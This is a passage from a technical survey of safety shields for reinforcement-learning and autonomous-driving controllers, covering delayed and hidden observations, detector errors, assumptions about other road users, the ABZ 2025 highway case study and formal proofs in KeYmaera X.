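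A monitor that compares each measured step with the prediction can detect many wrong bounds, but it detects a wrong braking bound late. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² looks the same on dry and wet asphalt because both surfaces provide more grip than the car uses. The difference appears only when the car brakes hard, and by then it may already be too close to stop. The braking bound therefore has to come from outside ordinary driving, such as from brake tests on the worst surface the car is allowed to drive on.

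## Late, hidden and uncertain observations

Engineers can measure a braking bound before the car drives, but the positions of other road users must come from sensors during the drive. Sensor reports arrive late, leave out anything hidden behind a parked van, and are sometimes wrong. A shield computed on the assumption that it observes the true state may therefore make a decision that was right for an earlier state.

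### Acting on an old observation

Suppose the ego vehicle in the car-following game is 7 cells behind a stationary tractor at speed 2. Accelerating to 3 is safe, so the shield allows it, and the gap shrinks to 4. Only braking is safe at that point. But if distance reports arrive one step late, the shield still receives 7 and allows another step at speed 3, which leaves 1 cell. Even full braking moves the car 2 more cells, so it hits the tractor. The tractor stayed within the behavior the model allows, and the shield's decision was correct for the gap it received.

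Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute shields that stay safe when observations are up to δ steps old. The shield stores the last state it received and a queue of the δ actions taken since then. These determine the *forward set*, which contains every state the car may be in now. In the example, the last state received has a gap of 7 and a speed of 2, and the queue contains one action, "accelerate". The tractor may have moved 0 or 1 cells, so the forward set contains gaps of 4 and 5, both at speed 3. Only braking is safe in both states, so the shield makes the car brake.

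The next table gives the smallest reported gap at which the car may hold its speed, assuming it also held that speed during the delay.

| Speed held | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

For each step of delay, the car must brake earlier by the distance it covers in that step. This simple rule works only because a standing tractor is always the worst case and braking is always the safest response. Suppose instead that a dog on the road ahead may run left or right, and the car is too close to stop. Without a delay, the car can still swerve away from the dog in either case. With a delay of one step, it must swerve before the shield receives the dog's direction, and no single action is safe in both cases. A delay-resilient shield therefore has to keep the car out of this situation, even though every state in the forward set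 is winning in the delay-free game.

### Computing the shield for growing delays

The synthesis program starts with the maximally permissive strategy ξ₀ of the delay-free game and works up to the required delay. For a delay of d steps, a last report s and a queue a₁, …, a_d with the oldest action first, it computes

ξ_d(s, [a₁, …, a_d]) = ⋂ ξ_{d−1}(s″, [a₂, …, a_d])

The intersection runs over every state s″ that can follow s after the action a₁. Each s″ is a possible next report, and if the shield already had that report, its delay would be only d − 1. An action is therefore safe now only if it would be safe after every possible next report.

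If the intersection is empty, the combination of report and queue is losing, and the program also removes earlier actions that could lead to it. Before moving to the next delay, the program discards every state that no queue can make safe, because a state lost at one delay is also lost at any longer one. A separate calculation covers the start of the drive, when the car must choose its first δ actions before any report arrives.

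The more obvious method is to store the queue in the game's state and solve the larger game directly. With three actions and a delay of three steps, there are 27 possible queues, so a game with 1.15 million states grows to 31 million. According to *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023), even a naive implementation of the incremental method was faster than solving the larger game with state-of-the-art solvers. But the worst case remains exponential in the number of steps. A delay of 1.5 seconds is three steps at two decisions per second but fifteen at ten per second, which allows more than 14 million queues.

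The proof also requires that reports arrive in order and never later than assumed. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) describes earlier work on controllers that can handle out-of-order messages and a bounded number of lost ones.

### Choosing replacements that tolerate delay

The *controllability* of a state is the longest delay under which some queue of actions still keeps the state safe. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use it to choose among safe replacement actions, as an alternative to robustness, which is the distance to the nearest unsafe state. With either measure, the shield averages the values of the states that may result.

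The two criteria can give opposite results. The dog leaves the car in a state with a controllability of 0, since any delay makes it unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI*, the thesis that extends this work, proves that such a state can be any number of steps away from a violation, and so have any robustness. Conversely, a car close to a parked lorry has low robustness but tolerates any delay, because the lorry's next move is predictable. In the car-following game, controllability can't distinguish between winning states, because a queue of only braking actions is safe from each of them under any delay.

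The thesis compares the criteria in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The robot does not learn. Each number is an average over 100 plays of 2,000 steps.

| | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, preemptive shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Score, replacement by robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Score, replacement by controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
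| Interventions, preemptive shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, replacement by robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, replacement by controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

The controllability criterion required fewer interventions than robustness at delays of up to two steps, but not at three. In most states, both criteria led to the same action. The driving experiments used robustness because it requires less computation.

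### Two cars at a junction in CARLA

The first driving experiment has two cars approaching a junction without traffic lights. The shield controls one car and receives late observations of the other, which may accelerate and brake freely. The model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres up to 100 metres, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s. Each car has 51 × 21 combinations of distance and speed, which gives the game of about 1.15 million states mentioned earlier. In each half-second step, a car can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or coast. To allow for the simulator's continuous motion, Cano Córdoba and colleagues overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking.

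The experiment used CARLA's default driving agent, modified to drive more recklessly, rather than a reinforcement learner. It therefore tests whether the delay-resilient shield can restrain a bad driver, but gives no evidence about reinforcement learning with such a shield.

Without a delay, the shield made the car brake continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it intervened earlier and for longer, and it often switched on and off during a single approach. The shield guards against the worst thing the other car could have done since the last report, and releases the brake when a newer report rules that out. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the positions and speeds in several dangerous scenarios, and the shields avoided a collision in every case. The researchers do not give the number of runs.

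| Delay in steps of 0.5 s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time, two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Computing time, car and pedestrian | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

Each of the last two steps multiplies the computation time by about 3.5, close to the threefold growth in the number of queues. Engineers compute the shield before the drive, so even 167 seconds is not a problem.

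The definition of a crash is harder to defend. A state counts as unsafe if both cars are at equal distances from the crossing, so two cars on perpendicular roads count as colliding when each is 60 metres from the crossing, even though they are 85 metres apart. The definition also misses real collisions. Suppose the distances are measured from the cars' centres, and both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If one car is on the crossing point and the other is 2 metres from it, their bodies overlap, but the state counts as safe because the distances are unequal.

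Which car is closer can also change between two decisions without the distances being equal at either. A car 12 metres away at 12 m/s and another 10 metres away at 4 m/s are 6 and 8 metres away half a second later. The exaggerated accelerations may have provided enough extra distance in the simulator, but the proof concerns equal distances, not contact between the cars. A better rule would forbid both cars from being at the same time in the area where their paths overlap. The model would then have to track each car until it leaves that area.

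### Pedestrians who walk, and pedestrians who run

In the second experiment, a car approaches a crossing with pedestrians, who can move up to 1 metre in any direction per step in the model. The rule forbids the car to exceed 2 m/s while it is less than 5 metres from a pedestrian who is nearer to the crossing than the car is, but it does not forbid hitting a pedestrian at or below that speed.

As expected, longer delays made the shield brake earlier. In some runs, discretisation errors led to states with no safe action, but the car never violated the specification. According to the thesis, a finer grid should make such errors negligible. The thesis also lists a limitation: the shield's behaviour is undefined once reality departs from the model. The proof therefore does not explain why the specification held in these runs.

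One metre per half second is 2 m/s, a brisk walk, and many pedestrians can run at 4 m/s. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² to the permitted 2 m/s takes 4 seconds and 24 metres. A pedestrian walking towards the car covers 8 metres in that time, and 3 more during a delay of 1.5 seconds. The rule requires a further 5 metres, so the car must start braking when the reported distance is 40 metres. For a runner, that distance is 51 metres, so a shield designed for walking pace brakes 11 metres too late.

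The proof does not cover this case, because the runner may be outside the forward set. After three steps, that set extends only 3 metres from her last reported position, but she may be 6 metres away. A delay also postpones the discovery of the error, because the report that contradicts the model arrives late. The designer can raise the limit to 2 metres per step, but the car will then brake earlier for everyone. In a separate probabilistic shield for a car park, the thesis instead models walking speeds with different normal distributions for adults, elderly people and children.

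### Road users who are out of sight

A delayed observation eventually arrives, but a pedestrian behind a parked van may stay hidden until she steps into the road. The usual model for such cases is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It extends the MDP with a set of observations and a probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s. The agent receives only the observation, and can maintain a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

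A shield that must exclude every violation doesn't need these probabilities. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use only the *belief support* B, the set of states with a probability above zero. After an action a and an observation z, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0}

Suppose there are three possible states: no pedestrian, a pedestrian behind the van, and a pedestrian in the road. The observation "clear" fits the first two, so both are in the support. One step later, the hidden pedestrian could be in the road. If the car observes "clear" again, the update removes that state, but someone could still be behind the van. Until the car can see the whole area, the shield therefore has to keep it slow enough to stop for a pedestrian who steps out. If she could appear 5 metres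 ahead and the car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed can be at most 23 km/h.

The shield allows an action only if every support that can follow is winning. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against unsafe states remains valid if the model includes every real transition, even if it also includes some impossible ones. A shield that must also keep a goal reachable needs the exact set of possible transitions, because otherwise its route to the goal might use a transition that does not exist. In both cases, the model must contain the correct set of possible observations for each state.

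Computing a shield is difficult because n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, each a possible support. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into smaller ones, for example the four quadrants of a map. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can check moves out of it. The method computes each shield separately, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

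The tests used grid worlds and no driving tasks. The closest to hidden traffic is *Evade*, in which an agent with a limited view has to escape from a faster robot.

| Task | States in the full model | Time, one shield | Time, shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
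| Evade, size 10 | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 s |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The published sizes support less than the paper's claim of a two-orders-of-magnitude improvement in the size of solvable models. Among the models solved in parts, the largest whose full size is known has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest model solved whole. All of these models are far smaller than the junction game, which has 1.15 million states, so unlimited uncertainty about hidden states takes much more computation to handle than a delay of a few steps.

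Unshielded agents averaged 3,153 safety violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either a single or a divided shield had none. During training, agents succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with the single shield, 75 per cent with the divided shield and 25 per cent with no shield. After training, both shielded groups reached 95 per cent.

### Imagined cars behind buildings

A driving system can avoid tracking every hidden possibility by assuming one particular hidden road user. Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, place an imaginary standing car at the edge of the nearest area that a building conceals. Their shield replaces the agent's action with emergency braking at 7 m/s² if another road user has priority and

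0 ≤ d_intersection − d_braking < d_threshold

Here d_intersection is the distance to the point where the paths cross, d_braking is the stopping distance and d_threshold is an adjustable margin. This condition is written by hand rather than derived by solving a game, so it comes with no proof. The shield does not brake if the car is already too close to stop, because d_intersection minus d_braking is then negative.

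Haritz and colleagues trained deep Q-networks for 25 million steps and penalised them for relying on the shield. They tested on random street maps with 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians, over 1,000 episodes. Their collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the average speed, so multiplying the published rate by the published average speed gives the approximate number of collisions.

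| Driver | Average speed | Collision rate | Implied collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on time to collision | 24.20 | 5.0 | 121 |
| The same, creeping forward where the view is blocked | 21.04 | 2.43 | 51 |
| Shield with a driver that accelerates up to 50 km/h | 23.03 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Shield with a standard car-following model | 23.01 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Shield with a learner trained on large random maps | 19.80 | 0.10 | 2 |
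| Shield with a learner trained on a small map | 20.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Haritz and colleagues highlight that the last learner's collision rate is 50.5 per cent better than the other learner's, but this is a difference of one collision. The large drop in collisions is between the drivers without the shield and those with it. Even a driver that only accelerates to 50 km/h had about 3 collisions with the shield, so most of the safety seems to come from the shield and its view of the road, but there was no unshielded learner for comparison. Haritz and colleagues say other vehicles caused their agents' few collisions.

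A hidden car that is already moving can be worse than a standing one, which has been called the worst case. If the concealed area begins 10 metres from the crossing point, a standing car that accelerates at 3 m/s² needs 2.6 seconds to reach it, while one already travelling at 50 km/h needs 0.7 seconds. A belief support would have to include both possibilities.

### Using the detector's confidence

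A camera system usually reports a confidence, such as 0.8 for an obstacle ahead. The shields so far need a definite observation, so a designer has to choose a threshold and discard the rest of this information. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep it. They write the detections as facts with probabilities and add rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". From these, a logic program calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

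π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the policy's actions. Actions safer than this average become more likely and the others less likely.

In their example the obstacle has a probability of 0.8, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the policy accelerates half the time and its other actions are always safe. Its chance of choosing a safe action is then 0.64. The shield raises this to 0.84 by lowering the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.22. But the car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle in more than a fifth of cases, which a mask would prevent.

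Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, according to the safety model, but they do not prove an upper limit on the risk. To reduce the risk further, they add −log P_π⁺(safe | s) to the training loss, which penalises policies that remain unsafe even with the shield. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the penalty can also train the networks that supply the probabilities.

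### A pedestrian the detector misses

A delay-resilient shield can fail when the detector misses a pedestrian in full view and reports an empty road. The shield treats the report as delayed but accurate, so it computes its forward set from an empty road. If that set does not contain the pedestrian, the shield lets the car drive on. The method of Haritz and colleagues does not help either, because it adds hypothetical cars only where something blocks the view.

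The result of a belief-support shield depends on O. If the detector in the model always reports a visible pedestrian, the observation "clear" removes states with a visible pedestrian from the support. If the detector can miss a pedestrian at every step, "clear" never rules anyone out. A person might then always be standing right in front of the car, so the shield cannot let it move. A designer can instead assume a limit on consecutive misses of the same person, such as three. This requires a counter in the state, and the guarantee then depends on that limit.

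A probabilistic logic shield uses the detector's confidence. If the detector gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.3, the calculated safety of accelerating falls to 0.73, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would not have reported her. If the probability is 0.01, the calculated safety is 0.991, and the shield hardly changes the policy.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) is one of two recent methods that explicitly account for the detector's errors. It builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The guarantee is local, meaning that after an allowed action, there is very likely still a way to stay safe with the required probability for a limited number of steps. In the paper's case study, the agent was less likely to reach unsafe states with this shield than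 with shields that assume perfect perception. The agent can still get stuck in a state where the shield allows no action.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates error rates from labelled data and puts confidence intervals on them. If a detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. If the probability that a pedestrian was present was 10 per cent before the report, and the detector never gives false alarms, a report of "clear" lowers that probability to between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. The shield uses a conservative set of such beliefs and allows an action only if it meets a stated lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps. The guarantee holds with high probability over the labelled data, if the motion model is correct. In four case studies, this approach and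 its variants were safer than existing methods.

In a POMDP, the observation depends only on the current state, so repeated misses of the same kind of pedestrian count as independent. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, three misses in a row would then happen about once in 8,000 cases. But a detector that misses someone in dark clothing at night will probably miss them again in the next image, so three misses in a row could be almost as common as one. The designer can add "hard to see" to the hidden state, but then needs labelled images of such pedestrians to measure their miss rate separately.

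## Other road users and the gap between model and traffic

Perfect sensors would show a car where other drivers are, but not what they will do next. A shield therefore depends on assumptions about them, and its guarantee is an implication:

G(other road users stay within the modelled behaviour) → G(the rule holds)

A shield computed from a safety game guarantees slightly more than this, because the ego vehicle cannot break the rule before another road user breaks the assumption. The proof does not cover what happens after the assumption is broken.

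### A cut-in, a tailgater and a red-light runner

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 108 km/h when a car at 90 km/h cuts in 10 metres ahead, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the other driver keeps a steady speed, the ego vehicle loses less than 2 metres of the gap while it slows to match. If the other driver brakes fully, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 17 metres to avoid a collision, even if it reacts instantly. With only 10 metres, it hits the other car two seconds later at a relative speed of 18 km/h.

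A shield whose model excludes cut-ins cannot guarantee that this crash is avoided, though a fallback that brakes at once will make it milder. If the model allows only cut-ins at 17 metres or more at these speeds, the guarantee covers them. Allowing cut-ins at any distance would make overtaking impossible, because the ego vehicle could never come close to a slower car in the next lane. Obeying traffic law does not solve the problem either, because the safe-distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues gives the ego vehicle three seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in, and the crash can happen within that time.

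If the ego vehicle is waiting at the end of a queue and the driver behind fails to brake, no shield can prevent the collision, because no action avoids it. On an open road, the ego vehicle could accelerate away. If it is driving at 90 km/h and can accelerate at 5 m/s², and no vehicle can exceed 144 km/h, a gap of 23 metres behind it is enough. With a slow lorry ahead, it cannot accelerate away, and the designer has to assume that drivers behind will brake in time. A shield can even cause a rear-end collision. If a tailgater follows 10 metres behind at 108 km/h and reacts after one second, and the ego vehicle brakes fully at 8 m/s², the tailgater hits it at a relative speed of 29 km/h.

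If the model assumes that cross traffic stops at a red light, the shield lets the ego vehicle cross on green whatever is coming from the side, which is dangerous when another driver runs the red. A monitor would notice the violation late. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² can still stop in time when it is 12 metres from the line, so it is certain to cross only in the last 0.9 seconds before it gets there.

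A shield can prevent a collision with a driver who runs a red light if its model allows for this and the ego vehicle sees the driver in time. The junction shield in *Towards Responsible AI*, for example, doesn't rely on anyone giving way. The drawback is that the ego vehicle must treat every green light like a junction without lights.

### The ABZ 2025 highway task

The best evidence on how well such assumptions hold comes from a shared case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The task is to keep a learned driving agent from colliding on a simulated motorway where all vehicles travel in the same direction. The agent can accelerate, brake or do nothing, and it can also change lanes if the road has more than one. In the open-source simulator, highway-env, simple driver models control the other cars.

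The case study uses agents trained with deep Q-learning. A *base agent* is rewarded for high speed and keeping right, and penalised for collisions. An *adversarial agent* is rewarded for collisions, high speed and frequent lane changes, which makes it a much harder test for a shield. Each agent observes its own car and the four closest vehicles within 200 metres ahead.

Two of the research groups built shields that check or enforce a rule while the car drives. Neither group solved an infinite-horizon game, so these shields have no winning region and no proof that a safe action will still exist at the next decision.

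In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) required the time to collision with any other vehicle (the gap divided by the closing speed) to stay at or above two seconds. The agent gives the shield its actions in order of preference, and the shield updates a formal model of the road to match the current observation. A model checker then takes each action in turn and searches for a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The car executes the first action for which the search finds none.

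The search looks ahead only as far as the next check, which keeps it fast. Tran and colleagues report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads, with a small loss of driving efficiency. Ensuring safety only until the next check is not enough in general, although they argue that it is. Suppose a car at 108 km/h is 95 metres from a stationary vehicle, checks once per second and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 90 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for one more second, 65 metres remain and the time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the shield allows the action. Even with full braking from that point, the car hits the vehicle at 57 km/h. A safety game would have excluded the state with 65 metres remaining from the winning region.

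Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, avoid this problem by using a distance that already includes braking. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

d = max(0, v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f))

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking deceleration. The car in front drives at v_f and can brake at b_f. If both cars travel at 108 km/h, the response time is one second, and a, b and b_f are all 5 m/s², then d is 65 metres.

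Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer replaces the agent's action with braking whenever the gap is d or less. A "super safe" version instead computes d as if the ego vehicle were at top speed behind a stationary car. Other versions also speed up when the gap is large, or move to the right-hand lane when it is free. They ran 24 combinations of agent, road, enforcer and decision rate, with 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds each. The table gives the main results at one decision per second.

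| Road and agent | Enforcer | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, base | none | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| One lane, base | super safe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| One lane, base | safe distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| One lane, base | safe distance, speeds up when far away | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| One lane, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| One lane, adversarial | safe distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
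| Three lanes, base | none | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| Three lanes, base | all rules, keeps right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| Three lanes, adversarial | all rules, keeps right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Over both decision rates, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without an enforcer and one in 800 runs with it. However, the adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210. The base agent, which tries to drive well, had 10 crashes in 100 runs on three lanes without the enforcer and none in 100 with it. On one lane it never crashed, even without the enforcer. A crash count alone can mean little, since with the super-safe version the base agent covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds.

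The one crash with an enforcer involved a hidden vehicle. The agent can observe only the four closest vehicles in front, and the nearest car in its own lane became visible only while it was overtaking another. Bombarda and colleagues doubled the decision rate and saw no crash in 100 further runs. This is weak evidence that the faster rate prevents such crashes, because an unchanged crash rate of 1 in 50 would give 100 runs without a crash about 13 per cent of the time.

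Before the tests, they proved that the enforcer always issues the command its rules prescribe, but not that following those rules prevents collisions. The test for a free right-hand lane, for example, considers only vehicles in front, so the enforcer could move the car into the path of a faster vehicle coming from behind and create the cut-in described above.

### A proof for one lane and unlimited time

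In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that collisions cannot happen between two cars on a single lane, however long the trip. They wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, which describes both a program's decisions and the differential equations of motion, and checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The model uses no grid, so it has no rounding errors, and the proof also covers the time between decisions.

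The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits and may change it at any moment. The model assumes only that neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed V, that the ego vehicle decides at least every T seconds, and that it can always brake at b or more. If the ego vehicle is behind, it is safe as long as

x + L + v²/(2b) < x_o + v_o²/(2b_o)

Here x and v are its position and speed, x_o and v_o are those of the other car, L is the length of a car, and b_o is the other car's maximum deceleration. The formula compares where the two cars would stop if both braked. It serves as a winning region, written as an inequality instead of a list of states.

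Before allowing an acceleration a that lasts until the next decision, the controller adds

(1 + a/b) · (v·T + a·T²/2)

to the left-hand side. (A car that would stop before the next decision has a separate case.) With two cars at 108 km/h, a T of one second and 5 m/s² for all accelerations and braking, accelerating requires a gap of more than 65 metres and holding the speed more than 30. Braking is safe at any gap. The 65 metres equal the RSS distance, because RSS assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates during its response time. At a gap of 40 metres the enforcer of Bombarda and colleagues therefore brakes, although holding the speed would be safe. Checking each action separately interferes less.

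As with a winning region, every allowed action keeps the inequality true at the next decision, and therefore at all later ones. A second theorem covers the case where the ego vehicle is in front of the other car and the safe response is to accelerate. Both theorems require that a crash is still avoidable at the start.

Prebet and colleagues then derived a formula that classifies each action of a neural network as provably safe or not. They used it in a monitor, which replaces an unsafe action with braking, and in a shield, which picks the network's highest-rated safe action. They tested both on a trained network over 1,000 runs in each of two environments. In the default environment, highway-env's driver model controls the car in front. In the other, the car in front makes an emergency stop and the ego vehicle can brake no harder than its guaranteed minimum. The figures for the default environment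 come from their slides.

| Car in front | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default driver model | reward 17.63, no crashes | reward 16.72, no crashes | reward 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency braking | reward 5.44, 99.6% crashes | reward 16.47, no crashes | reward 16.47, no crashes |

The unprotected network looked perfect in ordinary simulated traffic, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front braked hard. In the default row, correcting the finished policy by always replacing unsafe actions with braking reduced the reward somewhat, while replacing them with the best safe action did not.

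In 3.6 hours, the verification program NCubeV searched for every situation in which the network would choose an unsafe action and found 14,917 regions of them. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes with the default driver model, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 crashes with a braking car in front.

Better training did not remove the problem. Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network in traffic where a car began an emergency stop with 15 per cent probability at each decision. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car in front, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from these led to thousands of crashes. (The two counts are not directly comparable, because the second verification covered up to five cars and the first only two.)

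### Where the simulator departs from the specification

While connecting their proof to highway-env, Prebet and colleagues found several differences between the simulator and the case study's written specification, each of which would affect a proved shield differently.

| Specification | highway-env | Effect on a proved shield |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" slows the car | "Brake" lowers a target speed, which may still be above the current speed | The action that should always be safe can close the gap |
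| The ego vehicle's brakes may deliver less than full power | The brakes always deliver full power | The proof holds if it assumes weak brakes, but the agent learns to brake too late |
| The car in front may brake fully at any time | Other cars rarely brake hard | The proof holds, but ordinary tests hardly exercise the shield |
| Speeds stay between 0 and V | Speeds occasionally leave this range | The shield finds the state outside its model and switches off |
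| Cars move continuously | The simulator updates positions in short steps | A simulated crash can occur although the shield acted correctly |

The first difference is the most serious. In the simulator's default configuration, a car travelling at 10 m/s may have a target speed of 20 m/s. "Braking" lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car still speeds up. This invalidates any proof, because braking is the shield's last resort and in the model it slows the car. Prebet and colleagues switched to direct control of acceleration and trained new networks. Bombarda and colleagues used the agents supplied with the case study, so their enforcer's brake command presumably had this weakness.

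Prebet and colleagues widened the shield's speed limits to keep it from switching off. They also dropped a monitor that normally compares each movement with the model, because movements in the simulator differed from the model so often that the monitor would have disabled the shield in most situations. The shield that had no crashes in their tests therefore tolerated more deviation from the model than the original method allows.

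In 181 of the second network's 4,852 crashes with the default driver model, the simulated car crashed even if it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time steps explain these crashes, which disappeared when the steps were finer. If a simulator moves a car through each tenth of a second at the speed it had when that step began, a car braking from 108 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 91.5 metres to stop instead of 90, so a shield that correctly leaves 91 metres to a stationary car appears to fail.

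Mistakes can also remain inside the model. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) computed a shield in about 30 seconds and checked the shielded model. In two settings, the car could still come closer to an obstacle than the threshold allowed. Running such a check before training takes little effort compared with finding the fault on the road.

All the ABZ results come from simulation, and there seems to be no published test of a temporal-logic shield on a physical car. If the model didn't match traffic on a real road, engineers would have to change the model and prove the shield again, because there would be no simulator configuration to change instead.

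### Why each vehicle multiplies the work

A shield against several vehicles has to track them all at once, because a safe response to one may be unsafe for another. At the resolution of the junction game, an ego vehicle and the four others that an ABZ agent can observe would have about 1.4 quadrillion joint states. The number of possible next states also grows, and if each of the four can accelerate, brake or coast, the solver has to consider 81 joint moves for every action of the ego vehicle.

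Computing shields remains manageable with coarser models. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields for a highway simulator that enforce a safe distance of 20 metres over an unlimited horizon, with no risk allowed. Computing a shield took 0.1 seconds for two lanes and a fixed speed, and 50 seconds for three lanes and a variable speed.

One shortcut is to compute a separate shield for each vehicle and allow only actions that every shield accepts. The earlier method of splitting a junction into scenes does this with probabilities. With worst-case shields, this can leave the agent with no allowed action.

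Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 90 km/h, 10 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, while a car approaches from 25 metres behind at the top speed of 144 km/h. Decisions come once per second, and all vehicles accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². A shield that considers only the lorry allows only braking, and one that considers only the car behind allows only accelerating, so no action satisfies both shields.

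Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) deal with this kind of deadlock when several safety rules apply to one system, in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. Their program first keeps only the actions that every individual shield allows. It then removes the resulting deadlocks with the same kind of repeated passes that solve a safety game. They prove that this produces the most permissive shield for all the rules together. The search is faster than computing a shield from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many actions.

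For separate vehicles, this repair brings back the original computational burden. The program can find the deadlock between the lorry and the approaching car only in a model that contains both, which has 1.2 billion states at the resolution of the junction game. Without the repair, the ego vehicle may need its fallback in the crowded situations where braking is not certain to help. The designer can avoid the deadlock by assuming that drivers behind always brake in time, but then the guarantee no longer covers the tailgater.

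Vehicles with their own shields can support one another's guarantees. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, study shields composed for several learning agents. Composition can reduce the computation needed. In a convoy, for example, each following car's shield assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², a limit that every car's own controls enforce. Ten cars then need nine two-car games of 1.15 million states each, or only one such game if the cars are identical. A single game for the whole convoy would have about 2 × 10³⁰ states.

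Each car's guarantee in the convoy depends on the guarantee of the car ahead. A human driver who joins the convoy provides no such guarantee, though the physical limits of the car's brakes may serve instead. A crash at the front also invalidates the guarantees of the cars behind, because a car that hits a wall stops much faster than its brakes could stop it. In their verification for up to five cars, Prebet and colleagues exclude such pile-ups by assuming that each car drives faster than the one behind it.

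### When the model or the rule changes

A designer who does not know how other drivers behave can have a program learn the model instead of writing it by hand. Waga and colleagues (2022) build the shield's model from recorded runs. This approach gives up the worst-case guarantee, because nobody can be sure that a model learned from samples is accurate.

In highway-env, for example, the default drivers rarely brake hard, so a model of only their usual movements would lack most emergency stops. A shield computed from that model would let the ego vehicle follow too closely, as the shield with the optimistic tractor model did, and tests in the same simulator would rarely reveal the mistake. More runs help only if they include the dangerous behaviour.

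If the only uncertainty in the model is a number, such as the braking available on a wet road, the designer can keep more of the guarantee. The proof by Prebet and colleagues holds for all permitted values of its constants, so engineers can insert a new braking bound without redoing the proof. But the car must be in a state that is safe under the new bound when the change takes effect. Corsi and colleagues list *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) among the methods for adapting a shield to newly discovered model parameters.

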